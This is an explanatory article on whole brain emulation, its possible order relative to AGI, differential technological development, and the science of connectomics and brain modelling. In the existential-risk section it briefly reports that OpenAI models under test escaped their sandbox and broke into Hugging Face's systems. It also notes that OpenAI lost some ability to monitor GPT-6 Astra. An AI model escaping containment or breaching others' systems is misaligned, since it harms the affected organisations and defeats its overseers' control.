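# Whole brain emulation and its interactions with AI, cognitive enhancement and collective intelligence

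## Routes to greater intelligence and why their order might matter

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. Nobody has yet done this for a human being. Emulation is one of five possible routes to minds more capable than today's people. The others are artificial intelligence (AI) designed by engineers, AI built on principles borrowed from the brain, biological enhancement of people's thinking ability, and institutions that get better at solving problems with the people they have. Progress along one route can speed up or hold back the others, so some philosophers and AI researchers ask whether humanity's long-term prospects would be better if, for example, emulations came before or after highly capable AI.

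### The five routes

Designed AI is AI that people build from engineered architectures and training, without copying a brain. The language models behind current chatbots are examples. Writing for The Conversation in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two approaches: working out intelligence mathematically from first principles, and using massive computing power in place of insight, for example by evolving programs through simulated selection. He preferred the first because it would force the builders to understand what they were making. The systems of 2026 look closer to the second. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 graphics processors and acknowledged a serious decline in how well it could monitor the model.

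Brain-like AI, or neuromorphic AI, borrows principles or circuits from the brain without copying any individual's brain. For example, if neuroscientists worked out how the brain stores a memory after a single exposure, and engineers built the same mechanism into a learning program, the result would be brain-like AI. Ordinary language models also run on "neural networks", but these resemble brains mostly in name. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains.

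Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Whole Brain Emulation*). An emulation is one such running model, which some authors call an "upload" or an "em". People often confuse emulation with brain-like AI because both draw on neuroscience, but only an emulation copies a particular person's brain and would therefore have that person's memories and temperament. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Designing AI is more like writing the program from scratch.

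Bostrom expected that a cruder form of emulation, producing a distorted and only roughly human mind, would probably come before a faithful one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his 2014 book, adds that an AI built from only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

An emulation also differs from a chatbot that imitates someone. Here Sandberg and Bostrom have an exact definition. They describe a system by a state $x$, a rule $f$ by which the state changes under inputs $I$, and a rule $g$ that turns the state into outputs $O$:

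$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, *simulates* the first if the same inputs produce the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, $F = f$ once the states have been matched one to one, which means the copy has to produce the same behaviour by the same internal steps. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny errors grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation of the schoolteacher would then only have to do something she might have done next Tuesday, even if it differs from what she actually does.

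*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, however, it will most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A much fuller record would still leave out much of the brain's detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience contains under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits and that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses (the junctions between neurons). That leaves at most two bits for the strength of each synapse and none for which neurons it joins. The comparison assumes that most of this detail matters to who a person is, which nobody has shown. A good imitation that isn't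 a copy of the person might still be useful for many purposes.

Biological cognitive enhancement raises people's thinking ability through embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or implants. Unlike a statistics course, which teaches a student new methods, an enhancement would change how quickly she learns any subject, or how much she can hold in mind while working through a proof. The distinction from education is not sharp, since schooling can also raise scores on intelligence tests. Bostrom's book treats implants that link a brain to a computer as a separate route, but they fit here well enough because they improve a living human mind.

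The last route, collective intelligence, is the ability of a group or institution to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of its members. A hospital can reduce errors by changing how nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift, without any nurse becoming cleverer. The idea applies equally to groups of emulations or AI programs.

### Superintelligence, AGI and existential risk

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because a superintelligence would also outdo the best people at science, strategy and persuasion. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, so a designed AI, a much-improved emulation or, in principle, an enhanced human could meet it.

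Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though exactly where the threshold lies is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The scores exclude physical skill and give little direct evidence of which jobs an AI could take over. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is a poor standard for generality because it is not general in any meaningful way.

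Those scores are already old for this field. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether the model met the definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the claim some support. On a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the model generally needed about as many moves as a person once it had grasped how a puzzle worked. But several experts quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* rejected the announcement, one of them because AGI has no definition stable enough to judge it by. AI now seems close enough to AGI that whether it has been reached depends on the definition.

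An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The latter includes outcomes in which people survive but can no longer shape their future, such as a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Loss of control over AI could lead to either. According to ASIS International's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. Computer Weekly reported that the report, published early in 2026, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause this and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might. In July it emerged that OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a real but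 local failure of control, and OpenAI could still contain the models afterwards.

A permanent loss is worse than a temporary one, especially for people who give weight to future generations as well as to those alive now. If humanity could last another million years, it would lose one ten-thousandth of that time in a disaster that took a century to recover from, but could lose nearly all of it through an irreversible loss of control, even if no one died immediately. Superintelligence is the obvious potential cause of such a loss, because an intellect better than people at planning and persuasion could stop them from regaining control. People who give distant generations little weight will not be persuaded by this arithmetic, though they may still care about the risk to people alive now.

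### How the question arose

The idea of moving minds out of biological brains goes back at least to 1929, when the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined artificial parts gradually replacing living ones. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who predicted in 1989 that a complete analysis of the human brain's wiring was "only a few decades away". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts full human emulation a few decades away, although that is harder than analyzing the wiring alone.

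In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considered how emulation would change society if it arrived before human-level AI, rather than whether it could work. He supposed that human-level AI would be so hard to design that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. If neuroscientists meanwhile learned to model small pieces of brain well enough, they could assemble a whole mind without understanding it. Doing so would be very profitable, because an upload would be a valuable worker in a world without human-level AI.

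An upload could also make copies of itself. Hanson considered an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If even a few lawyers do this and nobody stops them, they go on copying until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept, and many of the lawyers still working are copies of one person. Over time, he argued, selection would favour uploads that value life even when it is hard or short. He nonetheless expected total wealth to rise and thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. Much of this depends on whether uploads arrive before cheap human-level AI. If the AI came first, it could do the contract lawyer's work, and there would be less commercial reason to upload her.

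Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute the year before. They kept to the engineering and deliberately left out social consequences. At the time, emulation seemed to them better defined than AI, because it had a clear goal that extrapolations of existing technology might reach, while AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. But they listed the chance of AI overtaking emulation among the things forecasts should watch for.

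In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats AI, emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations as alternative paths to superintelligence, and asks which order of arrival would be preferable. The question seemed practical at the time, because Bostrom thought the technologies for emulation could be attained by very roughly the middle of the century, and AI researchers in a survey he cited gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Researchers disagreed about the route. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on AGI included whole brain emulation, but none of those from among the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

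### Emulations before AGI, or after

Suppose neuroscientists emulate an experienced software engineer while the best AI still needs people to direct its research, and a company runs a thousand copies of her. Hanson analyzed one design in which uploads run about 260 times faster than biological people. At that speed, she would live through about eight months in a day. By the time AGI arrives, she and her copies would probably have helped build it. The people trying to control it could then get help from minds that began with ordinary human motives and can think roughly as fast as a machine.

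If AGI comes first instead, ordinary people build it at biological speed and have to control it with whatever methods are available at the time. Emulation comes later, perhaps because AI systems do the neuroscience, and perhaps only after superintelligence. If control has permanently failed by then, a faithful copy of the engineer comes too late to help.

Her copies could just as well spend their eight months a day making AI more powerful, so the first world may not be the safer one. Bostrom saw the same double effect in biological enhancement, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so bring machine superintelligence closer. He still thought it better, on balance, for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat sooner. More generally, order can matter because whichever technology comes first changes who builds the next one and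 how much time they have.

By late 2026 designed AI is far ahead. If Brockman is right about Astra, the first of these two worlds is already out of reach. On stricter definitions of AGI, reaching it would take either a long halt in AI development or a very sudden advance in neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo, therefore asks when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, which leaves more time. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, took up the subject because he hoped models of human brains would make advanced AI safer. He writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of this. Whether anyone could still change the order depends partly on technology couplings, in which developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another.

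## Technology couplings and the attempt to choose an order

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage. In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to arrive sooner and biological weapons to arrive as late as possible.

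Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, uses a narrower definition from a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues. On this definition, the aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive so that one reduces the risk of another. A new arthritis treatment would be beneficial but wouldn't make any other technology safer, so its place in the order hardly matters. The order does matter for encryption, because fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are therefore racing to install encryption that can withstand them.

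Safeguards added late often work badly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, resentment within the military delayed the work for years, and the codes may have been all zeros.

### If people eventually build everything

Differential technological development could be worthwhile even if Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is true. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. For example, Charles Babbage envisaged a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg points out that the conjecture can't be true of every possible machine, because there are far more designs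 than anyone will ever have the time or materials to try. It is more plausible for capabilities that somebody badly wants.

None of the bans that Sandberg reviews was completely effective, which gives the conjecture some support. Bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning without much trouble, apparently because so few people wanted it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code crosses borders easily. Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since people have good reason to lock their doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive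 that nobody developed them, even without a direct ban.

Some scientists go further and say that cutting research funding is futile, because somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom notes that they rarely say this when a government proposes to increase their funding. His main reply is that even if a technology is certain to arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.

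This is also why differential development differs from faster progress in general. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the online introduction *Differential technological development*, imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Changing the order in which technologies arrive could have a more lasting effect if it prevented a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

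### What counts as a coupling

A policymaker who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to be able to speed up one without also speeding up another. This is difficult when the two have what Bostrom, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, calls a technology coupling. A coupling is a predictable timing relationship in which developing one technology has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other".

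Two technologies can be coupled in two ways. One may be a necessary precursor of the other. For example, anyone who sets out to build telescopes must first learn to make clear glass. Alternatively, one may be such an obvious and attractive application of the other that people will build it as soon as they can. Dropping bombs, for example, was an obvious use of aeroplanes.

Two technologies can improve at the same time without being coupled. Weather forecasting and film animation both got better as computing became cheaper, but neither led to the other. One way to test for a coupling is to imagine extra money going only into animation while the price of computing stays the same. If forecasts would not improve as a result, the two technologies only share an input. The test is harder to apply when sales of one technology fund improvements in the shared input. For example, video games created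 a market for the graphics processors that AI companies now use to train their models. But hardly anyone could have predicted that games would help AI in this way when the first of those processors went on sale, so this is a poor example of a predictable timing relationship.

Powered flight and light engines fit the definition well. According to Sandberg, Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. A government that wanted aeroplanes in 1850 would have had to develop light engines first, and it could have learned this from anyone who understood the problem. The dependence runs in only one direction, because an engineer could build a light engine just for a boat.

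Vaccines and long sea voyages were not coupled, since neither depended on the other. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps several centuries earlier. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines could not have come before the voyages, and he thinks this would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. The claim about pandemics seems too confident, since the Europeans would have had to share the vaccine, and Nielsen points out that withholding a vaccine can turn it into a weapon. But a far-sighted ruler could at least have paid for medical research without also speeding up the development of ships.

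### How a coupling can defeat a plan

Suppose that technology A is safe, technology B is dangerous, and B would be less dangerous if A already existed. Without intervention, A would arrive in 30 years and B in 25. A foundation spends enough money to bring A forward by ten years. If the technologies are not coupled, A now arrives in 20 years, five years before B, and the plan has worked.

Now suppose that every year gained on A also brings B forward by six months. Both arrive in 20 years and the foundation has bought no lead at all. If B gains a full year for every year gained on A, then B arrives in 15 years and A in 20. B still comes first by five years, and everyone has ten years less to prepare for it. In general, if each year gained on A brings B forward by $c$ years, then bringing A forward by $n$ years improves its position relative to B by only

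$$(1-c)\,n \text{ years.}$$

These numbers are illustrative, and real couplings are unlikely to be so regular. If A requires B, spending more on A cannot make it arrive first. If B is an obvious application of A, A will come first, but perhaps by too short a time to be useful. The foundation could try to delay B separately, for instance by persuading governments to ban it. But if B is cheap to build and widely wanted, the record of past bans gives little reason to expect this to work.

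The result may even be worse than if the foundation had aimed lower. Bostrom worries that research on emulation might produce brain-like AI first, which he suspects would be more dangerous than the AI that engineers would otherwise have built. People who pursued emulation because they thought it the best outcome would then get the one they thought worst, when they could have had the second best by leaving things alone.

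### Which technology should come first

When people can choose which of two technologies to develop first, Bostrom recommends asking which one would reduce the risks of the other. His example is superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology (machines that manipulate matter at the molecular scale and might be able to copy themselves). He argues that a superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from a superintelligence.

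Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent from superintelligence and 5 per cent from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.80$, or 24 per cent. So it can be better for the more dangerous technology to come first. The argument doesn't depend on these exact figures, but it does depend on superintelligence actually protecting humanity from nanotechnology.

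Nielsen doubts that getting superintelligence first would make nanotechnology safer. If superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would make nanotechnology more dangerous. He suspects that few people now share Bostrom's 2002 view of work on superintelligence as a way to make other technologies safer. He attributes this partly to the fact that many people in 2002 were worrying publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

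Bostrom allowed for one main exception even then. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, so it might be better for nanotechnology to come first if it were important to reach superintelligence through uploads rather than AI. Comparing two technologies at a time may therefore give the wrong answer, because one of them might also help bring about a third.

### State risk and step risk

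The nanotechnology example assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom thought its danger would probably fall over several decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to work out how to control it. But waiting is also dangerous, and he distinguishes state risks from step risks to compare the two.

A state risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone deflects it. A step risk comes from a single transition and is largely independent of how long the transition takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger, though taking time to locate the mines beforehand may help.

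Here is an illustrative example. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a step risk of 20 per cent if it arrived now, and that 50 years of preparation would reduce this to 15 per cent. Suppose also that in each of those years there is a 0.1 per cent chance of some other existential catastrophe. The risk from waiting is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

To come through safely, humanity has to survive both the wait and the transition, so the total risk is

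$$1 - (0.999^{50} \times 0.85) \approx 19.1\%.$$

This is barely better than 20 per cent, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If preparation reduced the step risk only to 16 per cent, the total would be 20.1 per cent, slightly worse than without the delay. The delay would also make things slightly worse if the yearly risk were 0.13 per cent instead of 0.1. But if ten years were enough to bring the step risk down to 15 per cent, the total would be only 15.8 per cent. The result depends mostly on how quickly preparation makes the transition safer, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

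When Bostrom wrote the book, he thought the state risk was fairly low, so a decade's delay would add little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, part of the online guide to the book, summarises an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them. At least one step between the formation of a star and such a civilization must therefore be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something is likely to stop us too. The obstacle probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilization that built it. Other dangers, including some that might arise before superintelligence, could then be greater than they seem.

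This is some reason to doubt the 0.1 per cent figure, but not a strong one. The hard step might be the origin of life, which is already behind us. Readers of the guide also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without then colonising space.

Bostrom's comparison gives future people the same weight as those alive now. Someone who cares mainly about people already living has more reason to hurry, because many of them will die during a 50-year delay and advanced technology might have saved them. Bostrom also classed superintelligence as a step risk only if machines went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took many years, the transition would itself be a vulnerable period, and the risk would depend partly on how long it lasted.

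### Whether anyone can steer the order

Trying to choose an order makes sense only if people can influence the order and tell in advance which one is safer. Kelly (2010) gives a reason to doubt that they can influence it. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of discoveries that different people had made independently, 1,546 cases in all. Kelly takes this as evidence that inventors are largely interchangeable, so that if one had not made a discovery, another would have. But such a list leaves out everything that people could have invented long before anyone did. Sandberg mentions semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, which people had thought of long before anyone put in the effort to make them work.

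The essay *Are technologies inevitable* takes a middle position. It starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment about whether evolution would take the same course if it ran again. The essay argues that major kinds of technology would probably turn up in any rerun of history, but that their timing, sequence and details could be very different. One reason is that a technology with an early lead, perhaps gained by accident, tends to attract more investment, which extends its lead. If this is right, differential development is possible even though the completion conjecture is roughly true.

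Solar power is an encouraging example of how deliberate support can bring a safer technology forward. Early solar panels were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but people who wanted a substitute kept improving them. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. Lower prices led to more sales, which lowered prices again. The example does not show that people could change the order in which technologies as complicated as AI and emulation arrive.

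Working out which technologies are safer may be harder. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Nielsen finds that well-informed people today disagree just as badly about brain-computer interfaces. Some consider them obviously protective, because they might help people keep up with superintelligent AI, while others consider them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to dominate people. Nielsen isn't sure that differential technological development is defined well enough to be a useful category, and he wants several independent groups to keep reassessing any work that claims the label.

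Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable but thinks some are much easier than others. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Judgements are also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can then learn from its earlier versions.

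He also thinks that speeding up protective technologies is usually easier than slowing down dangerous ones. A single willing funder can start work on a protective technology, while stopping a dangerous one requires everyone who could build it to hold back. Couplings make this advantage less reassuring, because a funder who has overlooked one can also go ahead without anyone's permission.

Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies and for those with mostly indirect effects. Emulation fits both descriptions, and even its precursors are hard to identify. *Will We Hit a Wall* describes a complex network of technologies needed to emulate a brain. Most forecasts consider only a fraction of this network, and its slowest parts, which could delay all the rest, are not always obvious. Predicting what else a push for emulation would bring about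 therefore requires first working out which technologies emulation needs.

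## What emulating a human brain requires and how far the work has come

Emulating a brain requires recording the activity of its neurons, mapping the neurons and their connections, and building a working model that can control a real or simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues organise their 2025 report around these three capabilities. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards emulation, so few that one person joining or leaving can make a difference.

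A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal steps behind them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore rate brain models partly on their inner workings, such as how accurate the wiring is and whether connections can change. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. A model that meets their minimum standard for an emulation may still be a poor copy, because the standard covers what the model contains, not how well it predicts a real brain.

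### Recording what neurons do

Neurons communicate mainly by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons. Recordings show how often each neuron fires and what makes it fire. Modellers use some of these recordings to set the numbers in their equations and others to test the resulting model.

Electrodes can detect single spikes, but only from nearby neurons. During brain surgery, researchers have used one advanced probe to record about 100 human neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Calcium imaging records many more. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers alter an animal's genes to make its neurons produce a protein that glows in response to calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. The glow fades more slowly than a spike, so rapid spikes blur together. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only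 in roughly the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain.

Even a perfect recording of neural activity can't always show which neurons drive others. If two neurons always fire together, one might be driving the other, or a third might be driving both. Researchers can test this with optogenetics, which adds light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons so that light turns them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that emulation will need many such experiments, because very different settings of a model can fit the same recording.

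Neither calcium imaging nor optogenetics is currently practical in living people, since both require genetic modification. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. The proposed solution is to learn how structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and apply this to larger brains. If the relationship is different in human neurons, even a complete map of a human brain might not be enough to emulate it.

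### Scanning a brain

Mapping the connections destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons or splitting one. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses that join them.

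The images have to be sharp because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Connectome researchers usually want one measurement every 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes. But electron microscopy is slow, and its grey images show little about which proteins a synapse contains, which help determine the synapse's strength.

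Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers fill the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the polymer stretches the tissue as it swells. If the tissue grows to 16 times its original length, two structures that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Coloured labels can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue.

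Protein barcodes make the tracing easier. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins. If each protein were either present or absent, there would be 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, possible combinations. When software loses track of a neuron, it can look for the same combination further on. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a piece of mouse brain. But neurons can make these proteins only while they are alive, so a person would have to receive the viruses before death.

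The scale of a human brain makes every step much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel:

$$30{,}000 \text{ microscopes} \times 10 \text{ years} = 300{,}000 \text{ microscope-years.}$$

A laboratory with 100 such microscopes would need 3,000 years, or 300,000 microscope-years. Scaling up an estimate for the mouse brain gives a roughly similar figure. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that 20 microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain, at about 1,200 cubic centimetres, has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, at about 0.5, so it should take about 240,000 microscope-years. The two figures probably come from the same 2023 study, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic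 is consistent.

The images would also take up an enormous amount of space. At one measurement every 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> measurements. With two bytes for each, a human brain would need

$$1.2 \times 10^{6} \text{ mm}^3 \times 10^{15} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes,}$$

or 2.4 zettabytes. The best compression reported so far, a factor of 128, would reduce this to about 19 exabytes, which is still 19 million terabytes.

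Correcting the tracing by hand would be harder still. The largest piece of human brain scanned in this much detail is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. PATHFINDER, an AI tracing program from Google, reduces this manual work about 80-fold, according to Maximilian Schons's essay for Asimov Press. If it did as well on a whole human brain, nearly two million years of full-time work would remain.

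### What a mouse connectome would cost

The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce a map of the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

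That figure looks too low for a first attempt. Cutting Wellcome's proofreading costs 80-fold would leave about $90–260 million, and adding the original imaging costs brings the total to roughly $290–560 million. In the same Asimov Press essay, Schons himself puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, once the microscopes are paid for.

Reaching $100 million would also require cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy might provide this, but it is still too slow. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used it to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with 100 for an electron microscope. But light microscopes can be fairly cheap, with one fast design costing $175,000 to $250,000, so a project could run many of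 them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the use of barcodes as unproven at scale, and E11 Bio's test covered about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. It would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a $1 billion project to cover a whole human brain.

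### From a map to a working model

A connectome is only a wiring diagram. To make it compute anything, researchers need a functional model, the equations and parameters that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. What the equations must include depends on how long the model must behave like the original.

Over milliseconds, the main events are spikes. A common simple model treats a neuron like a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage $V$, which drifts back towards a resting value $V_0$ at a speed set by the time constant $\tau$:

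$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_0) + \text{input}$$

In simpler models, a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and the voltage then resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. These models may be more realistic, but they have many more parameters to measure or guess.

Over longer periods, the same wiring can behave differently. Heavy use can briefly strengthen or weaken a synapse. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond, can make one network produce several kinds of behaviour. In worms, signalling molecules called neuropeptides act over seconds to hours. A model without them might misjudge whether a fly is hungry even if it correctly predicts the fly's next movement.

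Over minutes to weeks, experience changes the connections themselves. Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on when the neurons on either side fire, and some appear or disappear altogether. An emulation therefore needs update rules, which specify how each connection strength $w$ changes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \Delta w$$

Here $\Delta w$ depends on recent activity and on the chemistry around the synapse. In a frozen model, $\Delta w$ is always zero. A frozen emulation of a chemist might remember a new colleague's name for as long as the neurons representing it stay active. Once those neurons stop firing, every connection in her brain is the same as before she met him, so she would forget him, just as she would forget the result of yesterday's experiment. Using emulated researchers to help make AI safe would therefore require working update rules as well as a map of the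 brain.

Update rules are hard to find because a connectome shows one brain at one moment, and nobody can scan the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers could compare animals with different experiences, but they would have to pay for several maps and separate the effects of learning from ordinary differences between animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how connections change in larval zebrafish, one of the most convenient animals to study. Some of the relevant processes also involve more than electrical activity. For example, young zebrafish can learn to stop fleeing from a harmless stimulus, but this learning lasts only if their cells make new proteins. According to the Asimov Press essay, no existing brain model combines accurate wiring and activity with neuromodulators, the relevant cells other than neurons, and connections that change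 with experience.

### Worms and fish

Maps and recordings are most complete for the smallest animals, as these figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings at the level of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half of all neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80 per cent of the brain |
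| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | about the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2 per cent imaged, mostly not proofread | up to 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | about a millionth imaged | about 100 neurons from one probe |

The roundworm shows most clearly that a wiring map alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. One reason is that its neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring map would not have predicted. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ from one worm to another.

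The best attempt so far, BAAIWorm (2024), connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm can wriggle towards food in a realistic zigzag. But its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the realistic activity is partly a result of the fitting. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour.

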